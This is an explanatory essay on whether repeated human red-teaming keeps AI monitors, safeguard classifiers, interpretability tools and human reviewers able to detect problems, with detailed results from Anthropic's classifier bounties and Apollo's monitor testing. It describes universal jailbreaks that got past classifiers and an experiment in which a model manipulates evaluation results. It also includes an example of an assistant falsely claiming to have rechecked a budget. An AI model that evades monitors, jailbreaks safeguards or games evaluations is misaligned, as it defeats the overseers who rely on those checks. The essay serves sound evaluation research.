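# Does repeated human red-teaming keep AI oversight and explanation methods able to detect problems?

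## What human red-teaming tests and how detection is scored

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The term is established in computer security. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, define a red team as an independent group that simulates malicious actors and looks for as many exploitable flaws as it can. Developers and outside institutes now pay people to do this to AI systems. Some of that work targets the safeguards that deployers of powerful models usually put in place to detect when the model misbehaves or somebody misuses it. Red teams attack these safeguards to check that they still catch what they should.

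Practitioners disagree about what counts as red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, but reports no consensus in the field on scope, structure or assessment criteria. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms hired to test other companies' systems described themselves as stand-ins for malicious hackers, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. Here, human red-teaming means trained people trying, under agreed rules, to make a system or its safeguards fail. The definition specifies people because most of the published work is automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, and people did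 the attacking by hand in only 38 of them.

It is hard to tell whether repeated attacks of this kind keep the safeguards able to detect problems, mostly because a detection score can rise for reasons that have little to do with better detection.

### The oversight methods and the exercises against them

An oversight method is any way of noticing that an AI system is misbehaving or being misused. The simplest kind is a monitor, which is a model or program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags suspicious ones. To test a monitor, attackers try to make the supervised system complete a harmful task without being flagged, and testers count how many of the harmful runs the monitor flagged.

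A safeguard classifier is a monitor trained to recognise and block harmful exchanges. The natural way to test one is to give attackers the same access as a customer, through a chat window or an API, and ask them to obtain an answer that the classifier should have blocked. A judge then decides whether the exchange got past the classifier and whether the answer was actually harmful.

Interpretability tools analyze a model's internal activity to identify its representations or goals. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Red-teamers often test these tools with an auditing game, in which one team hides a property in a model and another team, which does not know what the property is, tries to find it. The attackers are the team that prepares the model, so they need far deeper access than a customer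 has. They win if the auditors fail to find the property.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, produced by the model or a separate method. A tester pairs a wrong output with an explanation that makes it look right, then counts how often the reader still objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses restaurant recommendations for such cases. In one, an assistant recommends a restaurant that exceeds the user's budget. In the most elaborate version of its explanation, the assistant falsely claims to have rechecked the budget and found that the restaurant meets it.

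Red teams can also test human reviewers, whom Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a person to monitor an AI system well: the right information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. A red team can target any of these conditions. The usual test hides a bad case in the reviewer's ordinary queue. More broadly, Ditz and colleagues treat the reviewer as a target like any other part of the system, vulnerable to deception, bribery and coercion, and recommend simulated phishing campaigns and role-play as training.

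Red-teaming exercises vary widely. In the work that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, which includes automated methods, attackers range from crowdworkers with no stated qualification to licensed professionals and security specialists. Their access ranges from a chat window on a text-only model to a programming interface on a deployed agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering). Time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises let the attacker decide afterwards, yes or no, whether an attempt worked, while others use a numerical score. One set of instructions amounted to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm can have almost no instructions in common.

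### Turning attacks into rates

Most exercises report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved what the attacker wanted. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls this measure standard across the literature. The relevant measure for oversight is the detection rate, the share of real or planted problems that an oversight method flags. A 20% attack success rate doesn't mean 80% detection. An attack can fail because the model refused or the attacker made a mistake, in which case the monitor had nothing to detect. An attack can also succeed and still be flagged, if the monitor alerts staff afterward. An exercise meant to measure detection therefore has to record flags separately from attack success.

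Nobody has a full list of the real problems in a live system, so testers mostly rely on planted cases, which are problems inserted on purpose so that the right answer is known. Planted cases give a detection rate, but testers also need the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the method flags. A red-team exercise alone can't measure this because attackers send only attacks, so a monitor that flagged every message would get a perfect score. To measure false positives, someone has to run harmless traffic through the same monitor at the same setting.

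Attack success rates also depend on the instructions testers are given. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions from human exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each one against five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions with worked examples produced successful attacks 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that did not, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Because the attackers were AI systems, we can only guess how large these effects would be with human testers. The examples and definitions were also tied to particular templates, so other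 features of those templates may explain part of the differences. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", which still seems right despite these limits.

This makes comparisons over time fragile. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate counts as a measurement of a system's safety. If the rate falls from one year to the next but the instructions also changed, the fall may not reflect any change in safety.

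It also matters whether the defenders have met the attacks before. A fixed test set is a list of known attacks that testers reuse in each check. Reusing it takes little effort and makes successive scores look comparable. A fresh attack is one that the defenders have neither seen nor repaired against. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, sees what the defence flags, and changes the attack in response. An attack can be fresh without being adaptive, as when someone writes a new list of prompts and runs it once without looking at the results.

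### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers with the same ability can have very different detection rates if one is more cautious than the other. The standard tool for separating ability from caution is signal detection theory, which developed in the study of human perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people overseeing AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

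The model assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, which can be placed on a scale. Harmless cases cluster around a low value and real problems around a higher one, with some scatter in both. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version, in which both clusters are bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell problems from harmless cases. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer flags every case, and it represents how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging one.

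For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, harmless cases and problems form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, here at 0 and 2. If the reviewer flags everything above 1, the false-positive rate is 16%, because that share of the harmless curve lies more than one standard deviation above its centre. The reviewer also flags 84% of the problems, because the cut-off is one standard deviation below their centre. If the reviewer can tell the two apart just as well but becomes stricter about evidence and flags only cases above 2, false positives fall to 2.3%. Detection falls to 50%, because the cut-off is now at the centre of the problem curve.

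The arithmetic can run backwards, from rates to ability:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. With the lower cut-off this gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and with the higher one 0 − (−2) = 2. A reviewer who really had improved would be able to keep false positives at 2.3% and still catch 84%, which takes a d′ of 3.

| Reviewer | Flags everything above | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ |
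|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lower cut-off | 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Original, higher cut-off | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2 |
| Improved, higher cut-off | 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 3 |

Detection rises from 50% in the table's second row to 84% in the first only because the reviewers flag cases more readily, and they now wrongly flag seven times as many harmless cases. Judged by detection alone, the red-team programme would appear to work very well.

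Whether that trade is worth making depends partly on prevalence, the share of reviewed cases that contain a problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases contain one. With the lower cut-off, the reviewer catches 84 of them but also flags about 1,580 harmless cases, so roughly one flag in twenty is right. With the higher cut-off, the reviewer catches 50 and flags about 230 harmless cases, so nearly one flag in five is right. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best cut-off is determined by prevalence, sensitivity and how good or bad each outcome is. Attacks are far more common during red-team exercises than in ordinary work, so prevalence is higher, and reviewers may behave differently when problems are rare.

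Chen and colleagues recorded a criterion shift of this kind in AI overseers (models that judge another model's work). Five overseers made 4,551 usable judgments on 19 tasks, some with a planted error and some without. As the explanation accompanying the work grew more elaborate, the detection rate stayed between 99% and 100%, but the false-positive rate rose from 39% to 60% when the evidence had no label saying which restaurant it was about. Sensitivity varied between 2.25 and 2.68 with no sign of a decline, while accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the overseers had become less able to tell flawed work from correct work. Chen and colleagues estimate that the longer explanation is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. The models differed a lot. One of Alibaba's Qwen models went from wrongly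 rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96%, while the rates for two Claude models changed by 8 and 11 percentage points.

Detection was near the ceiling in that experiment because the evidence against each planted error was always on screen. At such high detection rates, the estimate of d′ depends heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates, so the rise in false positives is well supported but the exact sensitivity is much less certain. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same concern about people who work with AI advice, because scores for accuracy or for how often people agree with the AI can miss a shift in how much evidence people require.

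### Four things an exercise can do to detection

At a minimum, a red-team exercise reveals the true detection rate. If 40 of 100 planted attacks get past a monitor today, they would have got past it yesterday too, and the exercise has only made the failures known. Repeating the exercise is useful because the systems under test keep changing. Srivastava and colleagues argue that red-teaming has to be cyclical, especially after a structural revision of the application, and Ditz and colleagues recommend continuous red-teaming because software keeps changing after deployment. Neither argument implies that the testing itself improves detection.

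An exercise can also prompt repairs. The defenders may retrain the monitor to better separate harmful from harmless cases, which raises sensitivity, or they may lower its threshold for flagging a case, which moves the criterion. Both changes raise the detection rate, so the false-positive rate is needed to distinguish them.

Red-teaming may also keep human reviewers alert, since people, unlike software, get bored. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching, and that reduced practice and missing feedback erode the expertise that oversight needs. A planted case gives reviewers some practice, and some feedback if somebody tells them afterwards how they did. Ditz and colleagues recommend practical exercises, saying they reinforce recognition and proper reporting, but report no measurements.

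Finally, a red-teaming exercise can narrow the defence to the attacks that are tested. Defenders fix what the red team found, which depends on the team's instructions, and those may change little from year to year. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports a concern that red-teaming sometimes works more as a performance than as a way to reduce risk, and adds that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A monitor tuned to a red team's most sophisticated attacks might therefore be tuned to the wrong ones. In the worst case, detection of other problems gets worse, for instance because reviewers learn what planted cases look like and stop looking for anything different.

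More than one of these can happen in the same exercise. One would expect the score on a fixed test set to rise after good repairs, after a period of extra alertness, or after narrowing alone.

### Old attacks and fresh ones

A monitor's detection rate can differ widely between repeated and fresh attacks, as this invented example shows. A red team runs 100 attacks against a monitor, which catches 60. The developers study the 40 that got through, retrain the monitor and run the same 100 attacks again, and it catches 95. The red team then writes 100 fresh attacks, about as hard as the originals, and the monitor catches 66.

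The monitor's score on the original attacks rose 35 points after the repair, from 60 to 95, but its detection of new attacks improved by only 6 points. The original attacks were new when the monitor caught 60 of them, so the comparable score is the 66 it got on new attacks after the repair. The other 29 points measure how well the repaired monitor handles attacks its developers have already studied. That is useful if real attackers reuse old attacks, as some surely do, but it doesn't predict how well the monitor will detect new ones.

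Even the 6-point gain could easily be chance with a hundred attacks on each side. The fresh attacks also have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee, and people have to keep inventing them; *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes manual red-teaming as still critical for finding new kinds of attack. A change in the monitor's criterion could also produce the gain. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless traffic before the repairs and 7% afterwards, its sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.9 both times, and the whole gain would have come from flagging more of everything.

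## Three views of what repeated human attacks achieve

People who work on AI oversight disagree about whether these gains justify paying testers to attack the same safeguards repeatedly. Many of the developers and institutes that run such programmes believe that repeated attacks keep oversight working. Critics say that an attack tests a system at one moment and does nothing to maintain it, so repeated attacks mostly produce false assurance. Others would spend the effort elsewhere because they think human attackers are too few and human reviewers too unreliable for more testing to help much.

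The views overlap, because the critics mostly want red-teaming to continue in a better form, and some organisations that run campaigns also want to automate much of the attacking.

### Repeated attacks keep oversight working

The case for repeating human attacks is that AI systems keep changing, so an old score soon stops being good evidence that a monitor works. *Reality Check* (2025) therefore recommends periodic red-teaming, which can reveal whether an update has introduced a new weakness or undone an earlier fix.

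A fixed test set could pick up some of that deterioration at much lower cost, but supporters think people are needed to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's programme, running since 2022, in which outside experts attack its models. They find human testers particularly valuable when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted. OpenAI used their data to develop safeguards and evaluations that detect when the model strays from its preset voices. The exercise therefore produced a new way of detecting a problem as well as testing existing ones.

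Developers then have to repair the faults that testers find. When testers of DALL-E 2, an image generator, found a family of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. The company also tries to keep using each round's findings. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate a larger set of prompts from the testers' own, then used a classifier built on GPT-4 to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote every forbidden request. Ahmad and colleagues value such evaluations because OpenAI can rerun them quickly and cheaply. The evaluations guard against old faults coming back, but they turn fresh attacks into a fixed test set, so the company still needs new rounds of testers.

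Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives the clearest plan for making human red-teaming of monitors routine, and reports a pilot with Anthropic. Auto mode is a permission system that decides whether a coding agent's next action should go ahead. Apollo, which tests advanced models before release, inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. It also ran fixed monitoring benchmarks and more dynamic attack exercises. It made a recommendation for each weakness it found, and Anthropic implemented the recommendations.

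Several of the issues Apollo raises concern how to design a monitor. A monitor that steps in as soon as an agent makes a risky change will block a lot of work before any harm is close, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves few chances to act. Developers also have to decide what counts as a user's permission when a task runs for days, where an agent may safely send data, and how much context to give the monitor. With too little context, a monitor can't judge an action, but too much makes it slower, more expensive and easier to manipulate. Fixing the design seems more likely to help against untried attacks than retraining on the attacks that worked, which may be the best argument for human red-teaming.

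Apollo plans to repeat these campaigns periodically, beginning with the leading AI developers. Because developers release monitors and models on different schedules, Apollo proposes running a campaign when there is a new version of the monitor or when the risk from the models rises, for instance because they have begun taking irreversible, dangerous actions through overeagerness or error. The second trigger matters because an unchanged monitor can become inadequate as the agent it monitors becomes more capable.

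Apollo Research expects the campaigns to bring stronger security guarantees and a healthier safety culture across the industry. These hopes are based on one pilot, and Apollo's post doesn't include detection rates from before and after the repairs. Apollo also intends to use the lessons to improve its own monitoring product.

Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, extend the reasoning to the people who watch AI systems. Once laws and companies rely on human oversight to catch dangerous behaviour, anyone who wants to hide that behaviour has a reason to attack the oversight. An attacker who takes over reviewers' accounts also gains their far-reaching powers over the AI system. Ditz and colleagues therefore treat the whole oversight process like software that needs securing. They map how information passes between users, the AI system, the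 reviewers, the reviewers' software, managers and an outside advisory board. They then mark the five places where authority changes and go through a standard list of threats, such as false identities and tampering.

Ditz and colleagues propose six countermeasures, including red-teaming, encryption and staff training. They want to protect, among other things, four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must understand the AI system, be able to intervene in it, be free of outside control and intend to do the job properly. An exercise that slips a bad output into a reviewer's queue tests only some of these conditions, because the reviewer might recognise the output and still be unable to stop the system. Ditz and colleagues leave it to future research to evaluate how well the countermeasures protect human oversight, so for now the proposal rests mainly on an analogy with computer security.

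Supporters also expect attacks to keep staff alert. A reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for months has some reason to expect nothing wrong today, and failing a test reminds them that problems occur. The exercises that Ditz and colleagues recommend for reviewers fit this reasoning, and Apollo's hope for a better safety culture is a looser version of the same idea. This part of the case is the least developed, and neither source explains how long the effect should last or how often the tests would need to be repeated.

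Practitioners are cautious about how much red-teaming achieves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's programme, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the effectiveness of current efforts.

### A test at one moment maintains nothing

The critics point out that finding a fault does not repair it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems.

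Even if an organisation does all of this, the results describe the system only as it was during the test. If a developer updates its monitor every month and commissions two campaigns a year, ten of the twelve versions go into use without one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that no testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, because threats and user behaviour change as well. Ahmad and colleagues concede much of this in their list of limitations, where they warn that the findings of a single campaign may not reflect the risks of a system that its developer has since updated. Apollo's triggers would help with new versions of a monitor, but less with changes in how people use or attack a system, because nobody announces those changes.

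Timing also makes oversight in particular harder to test. Ahmad and colleagues compare the stages at which a developer can give testers access. Before release, even a model with its safeguards in place may lack the policy enforcement and the "detection and response" that surround the finished product. Testers who want to know whether anyone would notice misuse may therefore have to wait until the public has the system. Campaigns before release give the developer time to act on the findings but are the least able to test detection.

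Red teams can also test the wrong things. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* mainly criticizes testers for concentrating on faults in the model and neglecting the people and software around it. One of its examples is an anomaly detector that raises so many false alarms that staff grow tired of them and may miss real incidents. A red team attacking such a system could report a perfect detection rate even if nobody was reading the detector's alerts.

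The paper supports this complaint with history. It traces red-teaming to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games and describes the units that the US Department of Defense set up after the September 2001 attacks to challenge shared assumptions. On this account, red teams originally challenged plans before anyone had committed to them. For AI, that would mean asking at the design stage whether the proposed oversight is sufficient and practical, and continuing to ask such questions until the developer retires the system. Attacking a finished product every few months does only a small part of this. The paper acknowledges that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI, partly because AI systems behave probabilistically.

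The charge of false assurance is older. It comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey with the same lead author as the 2026 study of red-team instructions. The survey uses the phrase "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. It covers 104 research papers and six public cases of red-teaming, which involved models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, but no developer decided against releasing the model. Developers often withheld the details of their repairs, and there was no standard for reporting improvements, so outsiders frequently couldn't tell whether a repair had dealt with the problem.

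The survey also suggests why repeating the exercise might not help. Some testers who had little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. A developer's own red team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to enforce it. Another round would therefore probably test mostly the same harms, and the same people would decide what to do about the findings. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a developer can announce that testing took place without explaining what the testers found or what anyone fixed.

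Their evidence came from what companies had chosen to disclose by early 2024, so they could not easily distinguish a developer that quietly fixed everything from one that fixed nothing. They also report that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore ask for clearer guidelines and fuller reporting rather than an end to red-teaming, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends doing it continuously because systems drift.

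It is harder to show that repeated attacks make oversight worse. That would happen only if people relaxed because of the tests, perhaps by trusting a monitor with riskier work once it has passed or by cutting back on other checks. This seems plausible, but neither paper traces how it happens at a particular organisation.

### Too few attackers and unreliable reviewers

One can accept that red-teaming finds real faults and still think the money would do more good elsewhere. One reason is that the supply of human attackers is limited, so some propose automating the attacks. Another is that the human reviewers the attacks are meant to help are weak, so some propose redesigning oversight.

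Some of the doubts about human attackers are practical. Ahmad and colleagues say their form of red-teaming takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. It can also harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and handle disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues expect the shortage of testers to get worse as models improve, because more robust models take more effort to break and more capable ones give answers that only a specialist can judge. They suggest automating some of the work and saving human testers for the areas where they are most valuable.

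Apollo Research goes further in its plans for improving monitors, using automated attackers against a monitor and then retraining the monitor on the results. It hopes eventually to run many different attackers in parallel, because each would produce different attacks for the monitor to learn from. In the fullest version of the plan, the attackers and the monitor would train against each other. Part of the appeal is speed. A human campaign produces findings every few months, whereas an automated attacker could start again whenever the monitor changed, so it could test the ten versions that went untested in the earlier example.

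AI attackers can also be used to measure oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment in which an AI developer builds a sealed copy of its research environment and instructs a model to subvert the work there, for example by manipulating evaluation results. The developer would then report the percentage of these actions that its oversight caught, overall and by type of task, which would give a direct detection rate. The paper rates the idea's feasibility as only low to moderate and cautions that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight an organisation achieves in its real work. The gap between test and practice therefore remains even without human attackers. AI attackers and the monitors trained against them may also have the same blind spots, so both could keep improving against each other while the monitor stayed weak against people who attack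 differently.

The doubts about reviewers go back to research on how people work with algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee algorithmic decisions. He wrote about government uses, such as the risk scores judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant, and not about red-teaming. But if he is right that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, repeatedly testing reviewers may mostly confirm that they fail.

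He reasons that governments usually adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do. Governments then ask the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than the staff's previous job. In an invented example, an algorithm makes the right yes-or-no decision in 90 of 100 cases, a reviewer working alone would be right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two disagree in 26 cases, and the algorithm is right in 18 of them. A reviewer who overrules the algorithm every time they disagree corrects 8 errors and introduces 18.

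The reviewer can help only by knowing which disagreements to act on. Green argues that people are usually bad at this. They often defer to the machine, which researchers call automation bias, and when they do overrule it they tend to pick the wrong cases. Training can reduce automation bias but, on his reading of the research, cannot eliminate it. He thinks better design could help somewhat, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

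Green's other objection is that having a person in the loop makes officials and the public feel safe with an algorithm they might otherwise have questioned, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. He gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a mistaken facial-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

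Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human review it relies on works. It would then need public review and approval. Planted cases are an obvious way to get such evidence, so red-teaming could have a place in Green's scheme, although he does not give it one. If the results were bad, Green would want the agency to change the decision process or give up the algorithm, and presumably would not be satisfied with retraining the reviewers and testing them again.

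His argument applies more strongly when a reviewer has to judge work that the AI system does better than any available person. It applies less to checking whether a coding agent deleted files without permission, because the reviewer does not have to be a better programmer than the agent and may only need an accurate record of what it did.

Gaube and colleagues take a milder approach that gives the reviewer a larger role. They treat oversight as something an organisation has to set up deliberately. The organisation has to find people with suitable skills and motivation, give them interfaces and warnings that help them follow what the AI system is doing, define their tasks, and decide whether they work alone or in teams. On this view, if reviewers fail a test, any of these arrangements could be the cause, and reminding people to pay attention would fix only one possible cause.

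### Where the views part

Much of the case for repeated red-teaming depends on fixes from one round also working against new attacks. The critics' concerns make this doubtful when testers keep trying familiar kinds of attack. Safeguard classifiers allow a fairly direct check, because developers can retrain them after one round and then bring in new attackers.

Interpretability tools and explanations that reliably revealed what a model was doing would make a reviewer's task much easier and oversight less dependent on unaided human judgement. But a tool that works on ordinary models may fail on one that somebody has prepared to mislead it, and testing against an opponent is the way to find out. Green doubts explanations even when there is no opponent, because they can lead people to trust a wrong recommendation more. An opponent who controls the explanation could deliberately exploit that.

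The two sides also make different predictions about human reviewers. If tests keep people alert, reviewers who regularly receive planted cases should be better at telling problems from harmless cases than reviewers who receive none, and the benefit should last from one test to the next. If Green is right about the limits of training, reviewers who receive planted cases may improve somewhat but will remain unreliable.

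Repeated red-teaming could even undo its own benefits if staff learn to predict or recognise the tests. Apollo plans to start a campaign whenever a new monitor version comes out. This causes little trouble of this kind when the target is software, but human reviewers tested on the same schedule would soon know when to expect a test.

Whether the testers must be human depends on what automated attackers miss. In OpenAI's approach, people find new kinds of fault and automated methods extend what they find. *Reality Check* also argues for testers from the general public, who need no expertise in attacking AI systems and may expose faults that experts would not anticipate, such as those that arise in other languages and cultures. The shortage of human testers would matter much less if AI attackers learned to find these faults too. Otherwise, a developer that automates all its attacks could see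 its detection rate rise on the faults its attackers can find while learning nothing about the rest.

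## Whether repairs after red-teaming stop attacks not yet tried

Testing whether repairs stop new attacks requires several rounds of human red-teaming, ideally under the same rules. The closest public record of such a series is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

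Testers in these rounds looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. Anthropic focuses on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

### The first bounty and the public demo

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large round, a bounty programme that set ten questions about such weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on testers' own accounts of their time. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards gave. Of the 113 reports, nine contained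 answers to more than six questions, and none contained answers to all ten.

The result is less impressive because this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A classifier that blocks so readily could stop most attacks even if it were poor at distinguishing them from harmless requests. The round also exposed faults outside the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues judged that the best reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on an error in Anthropic's deployment of the system. Fixing that error was worthwhile but did not make the classifiers better at recognising attacks.

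Anthropic then built improved classifiers that refused far fewer requests, only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty testers' prompts against them, and a smaller share succeeded than the 0.5% that had succeeded against the prototype. They warn that the figures may not be representative, because the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

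They came closer to testing fresh attacks with a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They generated 5,681 automated attacks using techniques kept out of the training data, including some entirely new ones. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

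In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. Stopping over 95% of unfamiliar automated attacks therefore did not mean the defence could withstand a week of attempts by a few hundred people.

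Those people had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from the grader immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In live service, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers in response. A repair made during an attacker's search might help more than the same repair made months later, though the demo was not set up to test this.

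The numbers are too small to show that the demo system was weaker than the prototype, though that would make sense given how much less it refused. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the demo's rate of one in 3,700 hours, a programme of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

### Four systems in succession

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported tests of four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first, which they call the last generation, has one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads only the model's answer. Further testing showed that this division left weaknesses, so the second system uses a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This took about 50% more compute. The third system reduces compute by using two stages, in which a small exchange classifier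 screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a better one. In the fourth, the production system, a probe on the guarded model does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system averages the scores of the probe and a second classifier.

Paid testers attacked all four systems, trying to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack gets answers that meet the same half-detail standard as before on more than five of the eight. They divide the count by the number of queries, because some systems received much more testing than others.

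| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

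The production system's rate of successful attack is about a quarter of the last generation's. These figures don't give a detection rate, but the refusal column helps show whether the systems improved by becoming more cautious. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share refused approximates the false-positive rate. The system with the most vulnerabilities also refused the most traffic, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have achieved whatever improvement there was by flagging more of everything, as it may have done with the 2025 prototype. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic took the measurements at different times and on traffic to different models. The evidence is also weaker for the last step, because the production system refused somewhat more traffic than the two-stage system did.

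The time testers needed is harder to interpret. Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. No attack from the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all eight, and the serious vulnerabilities in that system took an average of 33 hours to find. The only serious vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours.

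Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises, so the quickest of thirteen finds would probably be quicker than a lone find even if both systems were equally hard to break. They prefer the rate per query because their other measures depend more on how much testing took place.

### How much of the improvement is chance

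The table gives exact Poisson intervals, calculated here from the published counts. Each interval contains the underlying rates compatible with the count if vulnerabilities were found independently and at a constant rate. The production system's interval runs from nearly zero to 0.028, which covers most of the interval for the last generation.

If the production system were as easy to break as the last generation, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Testers found one. A one-sided exact comparison, which also allows for uncertainty in the older rate, gives a p-value of about 0.15, so two equally breakable systems would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. Doubling the number of queries to the production system could have given clearer evidence of improvement, since finding two vulnerabilities would then have given a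 p-value of about 0.05.

The absence of a universal jailbreak in the production system is even weaker evidence. At the previous generation's rate of four per 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

The intervals in the table are probably still too narrow, because queries in a bounty programme are not independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and a handful of skilled people may account for most of the finds.

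Several things besides the classifiers changed between rounds, including the guarded model, which was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first system, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model matters much, because earlier work by Sharma and colleagues suggested that a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

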